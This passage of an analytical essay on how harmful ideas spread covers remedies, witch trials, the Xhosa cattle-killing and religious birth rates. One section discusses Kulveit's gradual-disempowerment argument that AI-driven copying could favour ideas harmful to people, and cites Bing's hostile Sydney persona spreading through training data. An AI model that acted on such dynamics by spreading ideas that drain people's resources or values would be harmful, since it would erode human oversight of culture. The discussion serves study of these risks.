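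The archaeologist Ben Cullen applied this rule to religion in *Parasite Ecology and the Evolution of Religion* (1999), where he objects to Dawkins's description of religion as a disease of the mind. Most believers have the same faith as their parents, so Cullen expects established religions to be fairly benign. His example of a harmful religion that spread by recruitment is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. It gained some 30,000 members in Russia in about a decade, far too fast to have grown through members' children. One recruit had to list her assets and promise them to the cult at her death, and the 53 children authorities removed from its commune were severely malnourished.

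A single notorious cult is weak evidence, since running clubs and chess clubs also recruit strangers. A proper test would take a broad sample of groups, record how each gains its members, and compare how the members fare. Such a test could use Cullen's observation that, even in an established religion, people usually inherit membership of the congregation but not the priesthood. If his rule is right, religions should ask more of their priests than of their ordinary members. The celibacy of Catholic priests fits this prediction, although a religion might also have practical reasons for asking more of its full-time staff.

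"Gentle" has a narrow meaning here as well. Transmission from parent to child selects against ideas that reduce the number of children who grow up to hold them, but not against ideas that make the parents unhappy. It can even favour an idea that presses a woman to have more children than she wanted. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes an argument by Newson and colleagues that people encourage relatives slightly more than non-relatives to have children. In theory, even this difference can keep birth rates high where people socialise mostly with relatives.

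Spreading among strangers also doesn't make an idea bad. In the models of *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, learning from people other than one's parents can help cooperation evolve where genetic inheritance cannot, partly because a cooperator who leaves no children can still pass on the habit. The blog post *Social Capital Paradoxes* makes the point less formally. Its author values many things that spread between strangers, and doubts that this is only because harmful ideas have taken over. Wider transmission removes a penalty on ideas that harm their holders, and generosity can harm its holders as much as a cult can.

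### Remedies that spread because they fail

In the disease trade-off, harm shortens the time a holder spends spreading an idea, but with medical remedies it can lengthen that time. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, model remedies that sick people copy from one another. Someone whose remedy does nothing stays ill and keeps using it in front of others for longer than someone who recovers and stops using a remedy that works.

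In the model, patients can give up on a remedy that seems not to work, so the outcome depends on how quickly they do so. Tanaka and colleagues assume that a sick person converts others at a rate of 12 a year and that the illness lasts two months without treatment. Suppose patients who stayed ill would give up on a useless remedy after six months on average. Ignoring deaths, they use it for an average of a month and a half and convert 1.5 others each. Patients using a remedy that halves the illness, and that nobody abandons, convert only one other each. But if patients who stayed ill gave up on the useless remedy after about five weeks on average, they would convert 0.75 others each, and the effective remedy would spread faster.

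Remedies that slow recovery can spread even more if patients are persistent enough. If nobody ever gave up, a treatment that doubled the length of the illness would win four converts per patient. Tanaka and colleagues think this helps explain why people have treated leprosy with a drink made of rotting snakes, and why horse owners in many countries still burn the legs of lame horses although trials have found it does not work.

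Effective remedies spread better than useless ones when people keep using or recommending them after they recover, or when the illness recurs and gives patients repeated chances to show others how they treat it. Hunger returns every day and only food ends it, so the model predicts far fewer useless ways of finding food than useless medicines. The model also assumes that people copy remedies without judging how well they work for others. Tanaka and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that an onlooker can rarely tell whether a patient would have recovered anyway. If people could tell, only effective remedies would spread.

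This process does not require anyone's wants to change. A sick person wants to get well throughout, and the remedy spreads because it does not cure them. Tanaka and colleagues considered selfish ideas as a rival explanation and rejected it, because it would require people to prefer treatments that do not work. But a patient could also keep using a remedy because she had come to value it as traditional or as belonging to her people. Tanaka and colleagues also note that norms favouring traditional remedies would make patients slower to give them up, which is the condition under which the worst treatments spread. An idea that made its holders loyal could therefore survive longer despite being useless, even though none of them wanted a useless medicine.

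### When machines can make the copies

All these limits on harm assume that people do the copying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ideas' dependence on people to spread them has protected people in two ways. Useful ideas, such as craft skills and ways of settling disputes, helped the communities that held them and spread as those communities did well. The most destructive ideas tended to disappear when their communities lost out to others. The paper calls this protection imperfect, and it was also slow. One reader of Kulveit's later post pointed out that toxic elixirs of immortality lasted for centuries in China, while handwashing became common only recently.

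Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken the protection because it could eventually replace people in every part of culture, from writing stories to choosing, discussing and even consuming them. Selection might then favour ideas that are easy for AI systems to understand and pass on. Their early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the articles became training data. Later, a few lines of prompting could produce similar behaviour in another company's model.

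The paper describes speed as a separate danger. Even if people remained the only audience, AI could try out many more conspiracy theories or political slogans and keep the ones that worked, leaving societies less time to learn to resist them. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will speed up existing evolutionary dynamics in culture and introduce new ones. A policy of slowing the release of new systems would give people time to adapt but would not change which ideas have the advantage.

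*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (Jan Kulveit, 2026) argues that ideas that rely on people to spread can only harm them so much. Kulveit observes that no cake recipe is millions of words long or ends with the cook's death, and that such limits are seldom noticed because every recipe has had to be remembered and cooked by people. His historical example is a nineteenth-century prophecy that ruined its believers and, by his account, disappeared along with their community. He points out that this limit fails when a virus jumps between species. A virus that spreads mainly among bats and only occasionally infects people can kill those people with almost no effect on its spread. Ideas that spread mainly between AI systems would likewise be able to harm humans and still spread.

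Writing offers a partial precedent, because a book can outlast everyone who believes it. Biologists have a similar hypothesis about parasites that survive for a long time outside a host. They call it the "Curse of the Pharaoh", after Lord Carnarvon's death following his entry into Tutankhamun's tomb. It holds that such parasites can be deadlier because they can still infect a new host long after the last one dies. Cressler and colleagues report that most models support this, and that among 16 human respiratory diseases, those whose pathogens survive longer outside the host, such as smallpox and tuberculosis, killed a larger share of patients. Among viruses that infect bacteria, however, the deadlier ones survived for less time outside the host. Unlike a book, an AI system can also seek people out and answer their objections.

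Machine copying can be added to the example of the invented creed in two ways. In the first, the harm to holders is that they give away money, and each unit of money pays for one copy made by an AI system. A holder gives at rate a for a time of 1/(1 + a), which adds a/(1 + a) copies to the total. In the second, AI systems make ten copies for every holder, regardless of what happens to her.

| Harm (a) | Average time as a holder | Copies made by people | With copies that holders pay for | With ten machine copies regardless |
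|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 10.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 10.50 |
| 5.8 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 1.21 | 10.35 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 1.15 | 10.19 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.09 | 10.10 |

When holders pay for the copies, the best a rises from 1 to about 5.8, and people last less than a third as long. This is because money does not have diminishing returns the way a circle of friends does. The best a also rises as copying gets cheaper, from about 1.2 if each unit of money buys a tenth of a copy to about 38 if it buys three copies. On these assumptions, making AI cheaper would by itself favour more demanding creeds.

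The calculation is too favorable to harsh creeds in one respect, because it counts a copy in a chatbot as equal to a human convert, and chatbots bring in no money. A creed that used up its donors would need new ones, and the supply is limited. Similarly, in disease models, harm tends to be highest early in an epidemic, when uninfected hosts are plentiful, and to fall as they run short.

### Indifference and hostility

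The main objection to Kulveit is that ideas would not become harmful to people just because they no longer depend on them. One reader noted that most of the world's ideas could survive without the Xhosa, the people in Kulveit's historical case, but more than nine million Xhosa are alive today. The reader argued that if ideas tended to destroy people they no longer depended on, the world's ideas should have evolved to be as incompatible with Xhosa survival as possible. Another reader asked why anyone would expect that, when the same reasoning implies only indifference.

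The last column of the table supports this objection. When machines copy an idea regardless of what happens to its holders, the best a stays at 1, as it was before AI, so selection doesn't favor a harsher creed. But harshness now reduces copying much less. Raising a from 1 to 100 cuts the number of copies by 80% among human copiers, but by only about 4% when there are also ten machine copies that don't depend on the holders' fate. With a difference this small, chance could easily decide which version becomes common, and a very harmful version would survive nearly as well as a mild one.

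Diseases that jump between species also suggest, by analogy, that ideas evolved among AI systems would be unpredictable rather than reliably harmful for the people who picked them up. Visher and colleagues report that such diseases vary widely in how much harm they do to people. Those from distant relatives such as bats tend to kill more patients than those from our close relatives, the primates. Nobody can predict whether a given disease will become milder or harsher once it starts to spread among people.

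When an idea spreads by using its holders' money, computing power or votes, selection favours taking more from them, because those resources make more copies. "Hostility" is the wrong word for this case too, but the objection fails here. Kulveit considers this the most likely danger, more likely than mass self-destruction. His argument is therefore strongest where ideas still need people's resources to spread. It is weaker for the distant future he also describes, in which AI culture no longer needs people for anything.

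*Gradual Disempowerment* and the 2026 post mostly discuss the loss of a limit, which is different from the appearance of a new incentive and requires different evidence. To find the incentive, researchers could look for ideas whose followers spend money or effort on getting AI systems to repeat them, and check whether the more demanding versions spread further. Raymond Douglas, a co-author of the 2025 paper, has made broadly similar predictions about chatbot personas.

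### Other objections and Kulveit's answers

A reader who found discussions of the subject too abstract asked Kulveit for concrete examples of how things might go wrong, and he gave several. People might come to believe that AIs are humanity's rightful successors and give them resources. They might decide to merge with AI in a way that leaves them as puppets, or plug themselves into machines that keep them blissful. An AI-made culture might gradually restrict people's freedom in the name of preventing harm. Or an ideology might claim to have solved morality and ask for sacrifices to pay for "fairly random things".

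Selection would not favour all harmful ideas equally. Followers who believe that AIs are the rightful successors would probably fund systems that repeat the belief, so their money could help it spread. Someone in a bliss machine recruits nobody, so her choice does nothing to spread the idea unless her fees help pay for advertising. An ideology that leads its followers to spend their money on random things should lose ground to one that leads them to spend it on recruitment. These examples show how people could come to harm through their own choices, but only some of them follow from the evolutionary argument.

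Another reader asked why the argument does not already apply to social media, where a platform spreads ideas whether or not their believers are sane or powerful. The reader thought mild versions of the threat were likely but not catastrophic, and put the chance of a catastrophic version at perhaps one in ten if people have trustworthy AI advisers. The comparison is good, but platforms still depend on people to watch, click and post, so a user who drops out stops spreading ideas. Social media is therefore closer to the first form of the creed, where people do the copying, than to either form that involves machines.

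Other critics doubted that AI-made culture could do much harm to people who remained rich. One quoted Tom Davidson, who argues that humans would still be the main consumers of culture, with strong instincts against dying and the money to reward systems that are good for them. On this view, only "superpersuasion", a superhuman ability to change minds, could get past those defences. Kulveit answered that money doesn't protect people in this way, because culture helps set the goals they spend it on. He also thinks that getting past those defences wouldn't take superhuman skill. The philosopher William MacAskill is not superhumanly persuasive, yet he helped build a set of ideas that led a substantial number of people to give money and whole careers to unselfish causes.

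The example shows that ordinary argument can redirect a great deal of money, but not that it can lead people to ruin, since MacAskill's readers could presumably see what they were giving up. One commenter points out that when a group suffers soon after adopting an idea, outsiders can see this and stay away, but they get no such warning if the idea does its damage slowly or to everyone at once. The belief in AI successors may be an idea of this kind.

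Another reader objects that AI systems can be expected to try to preserve their values, as people do, and to find it easier than people do. If they succeeded, ideas could not evolve among them in the way Kulveit fears, and building them with good values would be nearly enough. This is a real weakness in his argument, which requires AI systems to pick up ideas from one another and pass on altered versions. Experiments can measure how readily they do so. Stable values would also preserve any mistakes the systems' makers had built in.

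*Cognition spaces* suggests that selection might come to act on a person and an AI system as a pair, which none of these exchanges considers. It raises the concern that such pairs would be subject to pressures that are hard to see from the standpoint of human values. But the parasites that pass from parent to offspring suggest a more hopeful possibility. An AI companion that lasted only as long as its user stayed well and kept talking to it would do better by looking after that user, whereas one that could move to a new user every week would not.

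### Testing for memetic capture

Subramanyam Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* builds on the 2025 paper and argues that culture is the most dangerous place for people to lose control. Workers notice when they lose their jobs, and voters notice when their votes stop counting. But people judge culture by values they learned from it, so if those values change, they may not feel that they have lost anything. Sahoo worries most about AI replacing the friends, teachers and opponents with whom people work out what they believe.

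The proposed remedy has four levels. An index would measure human influence on culture in each country or region. Assemblies of citizens, chosen by lot with guaranteed places for minority communities, would set binding priorities. Regulators would turn these priorities into rules, such as a ban on companion chatbots that exploit loneliness to keep people talking. An international body would coordinate the rules across borders. New kinds of cultural AI would need approval before release, because Sahoo thinks people whose values had already shifted might no longer object.

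The index is a weighted average of four scores between 0 and 1. They measure how much of people's attention goes to works made by humans, how many decisions about what to show people have real human oversight, how much of their social time people spend with other people, and how varied AI-made culture is compared with human-made culture. Someone who spends eight hours a week with friends and two with a chatbot, for example, scores 0.8 for social time.

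These figures would be useful, but they measure who takes part in culture, not how anyone's preferences have changed. The index would fall if a man left a violent gang and spent his evenings with an AI tutor, but it would stay the same if a human preacher talked his congregation out of their savings. Sahoo acknowledges a further problem with the variety score, which could stay high if AI made human culture more uniform too, because the human variety it is compared with would shrink.

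The alarm can also miss gradual declines. A review is required only if a score falls by more than a set number of percentage points within 12 months. If the limit were five points, a score that fell by four points every year could drop from 80% to 40% in a decade without triggering a review. A second alarm based on the total fall since the first measurement would fix this.

The claim that captured people don't recognise their capture is harder to assess, because Sahoo makes it part of the definition. People who protest that AI has taken over their culture have recognised it and so don't count as captured, but an absence of protest also fits the theory. The paper calls Sydney a small-scale case of memetic capture, yet newspapers wrote about the persona almost at once and companies now usually adjust their chatbots to prevent it, so Sydney doesn't meet the paper's own definition.

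The claim can be tested if concealment is treated as a prediction instead of part of the definition. Researchers could ask a large group of people what they value, how they want to spend their time and money, and which changes in themselves they would regret. They could then give a random half of the group an AI companion for a year, repeat the questions, and ask everyone to recall their original answers. The prediction would hold if the companion changed people's values and they wrongly remembered always having held the new ones. It would fail if they remembered correctly and could say what had changed, whether or not they were pleased with the result.

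The random comparison is essential because people may well misremember their old opinions even without AI. The study should also record debts, health and time spent with friends as independent measures of harm. Even a clear result would show only that AI had changed what people wanted without their noticing. To show that an idea had spread because of the change, researchers would also have to find that the people whose values had shifted most later passed the idea to more people, or paid for more machines to do so.

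## Historical evidence: witch trials, a failed prophecy and religious birth rates

Models can show that an idea could spread while harming its holders, but we need historical evidence to know whether any idea has. The philosopher Ruth Millikan accepted that learning sometimes misfires and leaves people with useless or harmful habits. But she saw no reason why these accidents should regularly produce ideas whose purposes differ from those of their holders or their holders' genes. By this reasoning, a recipe spreads because cooks want to make dinner, and a bad recipe can also spread by mistake, but such mistakes don't consistently favor one kind of idea.

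Boudry and Hofhuis (2018), in *Parasites of the Mind*, call this "Millikan's challenge" and think talk of selfish memes is empty until someone meets it. They reject the view that all of culture consists of selfish agents, which Boudry calls "panmemetics". In *Panmemetics?* (2019), he applies the term to Susan Blackmore's work and contrasts her work with that of Daniel Dennett, who held that people gradually domesticated many of their ideas as they reflected on them more.

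Dennett (2018), in *Comment on Boudry*, agrees that people's own purposes are usually enough to explain why they repeat an idea. Physicists, for example, repeat E=mc² because it is true and useful. But he adds that most people who pass the equation on have only the vaguest idea what it means, and that nobody puts Newton's F=ma on T-shirts. Physics alone can't explain why E=mc² is the more popular equation.

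Boudry and Hofhuis also consider it too permissive to call an idea parasitic just because it is biologically harmful. A woman who uses contraception so that she can train as a surgeon may leave fewer descendants, but she gets what she wants. They argue instead that some systems of false belief have been through many rounds of selection, which gives their accidental changes a consistent direction. Dennett compares them to the lancet fluke, a parasite that drives an ant to climb a blade of grass. The fluke understands nothing, but flukes that happened to have this effect left more offspring. Similarly, when people keep only the copying errors that help a set of beliefs spread, the result of many such errors can look planned.

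### How one witch trial led to the next

Their main example is the European witch trials. Most historians think courts tried between 100,000 and 110,000 people for witchcraft between about 1400 and 1750, and executed about half of them. Villagers had believed in harmful magic for centuries, but a more frightening set of beliefs took shape in the western Alps in the fifteenth century. The Devil supposedly seduced people, mostly women, into a pact that gave them the power to spread disease and destroy harvests. Witches were said to meet him at night gatherings called sabbats, which they could fly to from far away.

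*‘Viral’ Hunts?* (Hofhuis and Boudry, 2019) shows how each of these beliefs supplied the courts with more suspects. Because witches were thought to work in secret, jurists treated witchcraft as an exceptional crime to which the normal limits on torture did not apply, and most suspects confessed under torture. A lone sorceress's confession might have closed the case, but interrogators assumed that a witch who had been to a sabbat had seen who else was there, so they demanded names. Because witches were also believed to fly, those names could belong to people in distant towns.

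Whether such a chain dies out depends on how many names each suspect gives. Suppose a court convicts one in 20 of the people suspects name. If each suspect gives 20 names, each conviction leads to one more and the hunt continues. If each gives 60, each conviction leads to three more, and a single suspect leads to 81 convictions in the fourth round. Inquisitors had usually been satisfied with up to 20 names before the trials in and around the German city of Trier, where one suspect gave 60.

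The Trier witch hunts began in the 1580s after years of bad weather. Boys confessed to attending large sabbats and named people they had seen there, including the rich. Dietrich Flade, the president of the university, had supervised witch trials before he burned at the stake in 1589. In ProSocial World's *Witch-Hunting* (2023), Hofhuis puts the deaths in the city in the dozens and those in the nearby territory of St. Maximin at around 500, a fifth of its population. City records from a few decades later show anguish over the episode, and Trier never held trials on that scale again.

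By then the Trier version of witchcraft had spread through news sheets, sermons and chronicles, which reported the trials across Europe, and through a popular handbook by Peter Binsfeld, a bishop who had taken part in them. Large hunts followed in Ellwangen, Bamberg and Würzburg, with child witnesses, low standards of proof and reports of big sabbats. *A witchcraft triangle* finds the same demonological ideas in North Berwick in Scotland about ten years after Trier, and in Vardø in northern Norway some 30 years after that. Print weakened the usual limit on harm, because readers elsewhere could take up the beliefs after a hunt had exhausted the place where it started.

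### The search for a beneficiary

The anthropologist Marvin Harris thought the witch-hunting system "too well designed" to be an accident, and concluded that the ruling classes had used it to turn the anger of the poor onto an imaginary enemy. Other scholars proposed that it served the clergy, city elites who wanted to control the countryside, men who wanted to keep women subordinate, or officials who wanted the property of the dead. Some anthropologists suggested that the whole community benefited, because a common enemy relieved its tensions.

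Specialists have since abandoned all of these as general explanations. Persecutors wrote about how dangerous witches were and how to stop them, not about how to subdue peasants or women. A hidden motive should still have produced a regular pattern of victims, but about a quarter were men, women often made the accusations, and elites turned on other elites. Trials were expensive, and prosecutors seldom received the property of the dead. Large hunts left neighbours terrified of one another rather than relieving tensions.

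Hofhuis and Boudry propose that nobody designed the system. Ideas about witches varied from place to place. In the province of Holland, people who believed in the sabbat at all tended to picture a modest dance nearby with a few witches, and trials rarely led to more than a few executions. At Wiesensteig in 1562, reports of dozens of witches at a sabbat led to 62 executions, which attracted attention and encouraged large hunts elsewhere. Officials in other towns read about the spectacular trials, not the small ones, and so adopted the beliefs that had produced them. Over several rounds of this, the beliefs became more likely to cause large hunts.

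The most famous witch-hunting manual supports this account because it mentions the sabbat only in passing. Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar, published the *Hammer of Witches* in 1487 to persuade others to hunt witches as he did. Versions of the sabbat idea already existed, and nothing would have helped his cause more, but Hofhuis and Boudry suggest that he did not see how useful it could be. If so, Kramer was the system's keenest promoter but contributed little to its most effective part.

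They also reject two other evolutionary explanations. One is that witch-hunting helped whole groups outcompete their rivals, but large hunts damaged communities and came and went too quickly for that. The other is that the beliefs became common by chance, which they reject because the beliefs fit their apparent function too well. This second argument is weaker, because historians know which beliefs accompanied the largest hunts, and with hindsight almost any such belief can be made to look useful.

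Records from 553 Central European towns and cities between 1400 and 1650 support part of the account. Only about a quarter ever held a witch trial. A town was more likely to hold its first if nearby courts had recently tried many people, or if it had trade links with well-connected towns. The odds of a first trial were also about 30% higher when printers had issued nearly three editions of the *Hammer* in the previous decade rather than one, so Kramer's book may have mattered more than Hofhuis and Boudry allow.

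These figures suggest that towns learned witch-hunting from one another. The selection account also requires that towns preferentially copied the versions with large sabbats and flying witches, which the figures do not show. To test that, historians could record which beliefs appear in each surviving trial record, how many people died, and which of those beliefs turn up in later trials elsewhere. They would need to include the many small trials that nobody wrote pamphlets about.

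### Objections and a rival explanation

The philosopher Mary Midgley had already used the witch trials as an argument against memes. She thought that historians could understand the trials only by studying what people feared and intended, and that memes explained nothing. Hofhuis and Boudry accept the first point. Their account depends on those fears, because a magistrate who was not afraid of witches would have had no reason to copy Trier.

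Margaret Farrell, who studies the philosophy of biology, makes a more precise objection in Nautilus' *Why Did Witch Hunts Go Viral?* (2019). Torture and forced naming obviously made the hunts self-reinforcing, she argues, and calling the beliefs "selfish" only restates this in Darwinian terms. She is right that torture and forced naming are enough to explain how any one hunt grew. But they don't explain how torture and the beliefs in sabbats and flight came to be combined, or why that combination reached so many towns. Selection is a possible explanation for both.

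Farrell's own suggestion is that people conformed. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, about a third of people gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after seven actors had given the same answer. Perhaps only a few people in each town believed there were witches among them, and the rest went along. Some frightened neighbours surely did. But as Farrell acknowledges, this doesn't explain why people conformed to these particular beliefs.

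Leeson and Russ (2017), in *Witch Trials*, argue that the trials did benefit the churches. After the Reformation, Catholic and Protestant churches competed for followers in much of Europe, and each could advertise its power over the Devil by prosecuting witches. In Spain and Italy, where Catholicism had no serious rival, the church had little need to advertise. They tested this with records of 43,240 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries, using 424 battles in Europe's religious wars as a measure of competition.

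Each additional battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8% more people on trial. Adjusting for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of Europe reduced this to about 3%. Trials had no clear relationship with battles fought one or two decades later, which is reassuring because a later battle cannot cause an earlier trial. Cold weather, a popular explanation because people blamed witches for failed harvests, had no clear effect.

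The link between battles and witch trials is weaker than these results suggest. Switzerland had four battles and tried 9,796 people, while the Netherlands had 54 battles and tried only 369. Without allowing for country or decade, the number of battles accounts for only about 6% of the variation in trials. Among the 553 towns, religious battles nearby made a first trial less likely, although a larger number of recent battles overall made it more likely. Battles are a rough measure of competition for worshippers, and Leeson and Russ used them because no systematic figures exist for how many Catholics and Protestants lived in each place. Without those figures, it is also hard to tell whether burning witches ever won a church any followers.

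The church competition and selection accounts can both be true because they explain different things. Competition could explain why officials in some regions wanted to prosecute witches. It doesn't explain why people believed that witches flew and knew each other's names, since a church could have advertised its zeal by trying village sorceresses one at a time. The selection account tries to explain those beliefs.

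### Fear without new desires

Hofhuis and Boudry's case is mainly an example of changed beliefs. The people of Trier already wanted to protect their crops and children. They came to believe that a conspiracy of witches was attacking both, and they acted on that belief. A magistrate convinced that there were no sabbats would have had no further use for the names of people said to attend them. The suspects who supplied those names did not have to believe anything, or want anything except an end to the pain.

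Some people's wants probably did change. A man who built a career on finding witches may have grown attached to the work, and towns that admired zeal may have produced more of it. But the historian Wolfgang Behringer found that the misery of the trials weighed heavily on most of the commissioners who ran them, which does not suggest that they came to enjoy the work. Nobody has a record of what these men valued before they read their first handbook. The trials are therefore good evidence that an idea can spread while ruining the people who hold it, but not that it spreads by changing what they want.

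If an idea hasn't changed what people want, they can in principle learn that it is false and drop it. After the worst witch hunts of the early seventeenth century, criticism of the courts' methods became more common and better argued, and from the 1630s the hunts tended to become milder. Hofhuis and Boudry compare this to immunity after an epidemic. The comparison is loose, but people could see the damage the hunts did and had reason to object.

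### The Xhosa cattle-killing

Kulveit's example of a prophecy that ruined its believers comes from what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a Xhosa girl of about fourteen, reported a vision on the banks of the Gxarha River. According to the prophecy, if people killed their cattle, stopped cultivating the land and gave up witchcraft, their ancestors would rise from the dead, new cattle would come out of the ground, and the sea would swallow the whites. Meanwhile, they were to dig large grain pits and build new houses and cattle folds.

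Between April 1856 and May 1857, about 85% of Xhosa men killed their cattle and destroyed their corn. Historians estimate that they slaughtered 400,000 cattle, 40,000 people starved to death, and at least another 40,000 left home in search of food. Some accounts give 80,000 deaths, perhaps because they count those who left among the dead. The refugees are also hard to count, because some entered the Cape Colony illegally and others fled to neighbouring territories.

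The prophecy came after decades of losses. According to the historian Peires, the Xhosa lost large areas of land in wars with the colony in 1812 and 1819, and Britain annexed about half of what he calls Xhosaland in 1847. A revolt named after Mlanjeni, the diviner who treated the Xhosa armies with medicines, began in 1850 and ended in defeat in 1853. From 1854, lungsickness spread through the herds, so a man who killed his cattle in 1856 may have expected to lose many anyway. The disaster that followed the killing left the Xhosa more exposed to British rule, and many survivors had to work for the colonists, according to South African History Online.

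As with the witch trials, the prophecy mostly appealed to wants that people already had: healthy cattle, their dead relatives and their land. Their belief about how to get these things changed, and the killing stopped once that belief had plainly failed. What people valued in one another may also have changed somewhat. Believers became known as "the Submissive" and those who refused as "the Unyielding", and the Xhosa writer William Gqoba recalled that fathers fell out with sons and brothers with brothers. It is hard to tell whether the prophecy created this division or revealed an older one.

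Kulveit says that the idea disappeared along with the community that held it. But many believers survived, and they had a simpler reason to give up the prophecy, since the dead had not risen. A prophecy that had done them no harm might have disappeared for the same reason.

The Millerites, an American movement, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he didn't, some of them reinterpreted the date as an event in heaven, and this group gave rise to the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members. A religious movement can therefore survive a failed prediction if enough believers remain with the means to carry on. This gives some support to Kulveit, but the Millerites and the Xhosa differed in so many ways, above all in the Xhosa's experience of colonial conquest, that the comparison isn't conclusive. Among the Xhosa, belief in prophecy also survived the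 failure of one prophet, since they followed Nongqawuse only three years after Mlanjeni's war ended in defeat.

### Doctrines about wanting children

Religious teachings about family size are a closer example of changed preferences, because they are openly meant to change what people want. The Shakers, a Christian sect who lived in shared villages, taught that sex was sinful, even within marriage. With no births, they depended on converts and children they took in. The Hutterites and the Old Order Amish, both descended from the sixteenth-century Anabaptist movement, teach that children are a blessing, discourage contraception and seek few converts. The table compares the groups' approximate numbers and the growth rates calculated from them.

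| Group | Main source of members | Starting size | Later size | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakers, growing | Converts and adopted children | 9 (1774) | 4,000 (1840) | +10% |
| Shakers, shrinking | Converts and adopted children | 4,000 (1840) | 2 or 3 (2020s) | −4% |
| Hutterites | Births | 443 (1880) | 8,542 (1950) | +4.3% |
| Amish | Births | 5,000 (1900) | 400,000 (2024) | +3.6% |

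The Hutterite figures come from Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer (1953), who found that women nearing the end of their childbearing years typically had about ten children. Hutterite families have become much smaller since then. The recent Amish figure is from the Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania.

At their fastest, the Shakers grew more than twice as fast as the Hutterites. Recruitment can outpace births because one persuasive member can win several converts in a year. But the Shakers had to recruit each new generation, and fewer people joined after the mid-nineteenth century. Historians usually attribute this to the growth of factory work and cities, which gave poor families and single women other ways to live, and to orphanages, which took in children the Shakers might otherwise have raised. Most of the children the Shakers did raise left as adults.

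The Amish gained members more steadily, through births. Suppose that each couple has six children and that 85% of them join the church as adults, which is close to the usual estimates. Each couple then produces about five new members, so the church multiplies by about 2.5 in each generation. With generations of 27 years, 5,000 people in 1900 would have become about 370,000 by 2024, so births and retention can account for nearly all of the growth. With six children per couple, the church could lose two thirds of its children and still stay the same size.

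Neither teaching is necessarily parasitic if judged by health, safety and solvency. Shaker villages fed and housed their members securely, and some women had good reason to fear pregnancy. Ann Lee, who led the group to America, had lost all four of her children. Her history also illustrates why it is hard to tell whether the teaching persuaded people who wanted families to give them up or attracted people who already wanted to avoid marriage.

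The difficulty is different for the Amish, since nearly all are born into the church. Growing up Amish probably shapes how many children they want. But most Amish children leave school after the eighth grade, and family and friends may shun adults who break their baptismal vows, so some people may stay because leaving is too hard. Those who want small families may also be more likely to leave, which would partly explain why those who remain want large ones. A survey that asked Amish teenagers how many children they wanted, then followed both those who stayed and those who left, could separate these explanations.

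### Whether large religious families take over

A religion whose members have more children than their neighbours will not necessarily become the majority eventually. Suppose that religious couples have three children and secular couples have 1.8, that everyone marries within their own group, and that nobody converts to religion. The religious share of the population then depends on how many children of religious couples leave the religion.

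| Children who leave the religion | Religious share in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 40% or more | 0% |

If 40% of children leave the religion, a religious couple with three children raises an average of only 1.8 religious adults, the same as the number of children a secular couple raises. The secular group also gains everyone who leaves, so the religious share keeps falling despite the larger families. In *Religion, fertility and genes* (2011), the economist Robert Rowthorn studied a fuller model in which a gene makes people more inclined to be religious. Defections also lower the religion's final share in this model, but people who leave still carry the gene, so it can become common even where many have left. The model assumes that such a gene exists and that the difference in birth rates lasts, and both assumptions are open to doubt.

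The best-known data come from American Protestants. During the twentieth century, conservative churches grew relative to mainline ones such as the Methodists and Episcopalians. Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde (2001) found that women in conservative churches had more children and had them earlier, which accounted for about three quarters of the shift among people born between 1903 and 1973. Many observers had assumed that people were switching to stricter religion.

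Since then, people leaving religion has mattered more than birth rates. The share of American adults with no religion rose from about 5% in the early 1970s to more than a quarter in the early 2020s, even though religious Americans had more children throughout. High fertility can decide which of two churches grows when both keep their young people, but it does little to offset a general loss of belief. Very strict groups may do better because so many of their children stay.

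A religion can grow through births without making people want children. Conservative churches may have had more members who lived in rural areas or had less schooling, and these groups had larger families anyway. To attribute the growth to doctrine, researchers would need to compare otherwise similar people in different churches, or find a church that changed its teaching and see whether births changed afterwards.

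### Small families and people outside the family

The opposite preference has spread much further. Over the past two centuries, people in most countries have come to want fewer children. Lesley Newson and colleagues link this to people talking less with relatives and more with friends and coworkers, who encourage them slightly less to have children. This shift happens when a young woman leaves her village for a city or takes a job. Newson's group predicted that families would shrink over several generations, as each generation heard less encouragement and passed on less.

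They tested part of this in 2007 by asking women to role-play advising a younger woman, either as her mother or as her friend. Those playing the mother gave advice more favourable to having children. But they were acting out what they thought a mother would say, which may differ from what mothers do say, and the study didn't measure births. Richer and better-educated people also tend to meet more non-relatives, and they may want smaller families for other reasons.

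Television offers a cleaner comparison, because a viewer has no family tie to the characters. *Soap Operas and Fertility*, by Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012), examined the spread of the Globo network across Brazil. Most of the heroines in Globo's soap operas had one child or none. The signal reached areas at different times, so the researchers could compare each area before and after it arrived, and also with areas that did not yet have it. After the signal arrived, women in an area became about 5% less likely to give birth in a given year. The researchers could not directly observe whether viewers now wanted fewer children or had only learned that small families were possible.

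Even if these explanations are right, they differ from the claim that an idea spreads because it changes preferences. In Newson's account, the mix of people in a woman's life changes first, and her preferences follow. For the small-family idea to spread because it changes preferences, having fewer children would have to lead women to pass the idea on to more people. Boyd and Richerson suggest that smaller families free parents to win prestige, and that others then imitate those parents. This is one way it could happen, but the Brazilian results do not test it.

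### Cases that nobody remembers

Historical records can trace an idea over centuries, far longer than any experiment could. No laboratory study could have shown that the Amish would outnumber the Shakers by more than 100,000 to one. But writers on harmful ideas tend to choose memorable examples, such as Trier or the cattle-killing. They seldom mention the three quarters of Central European towns in the sample that never tried a witch, or the prophets whom nobody followed. If researchers look only at ideas that spread, they will find some feature that appears to explain the spread, whether or not it contributed.

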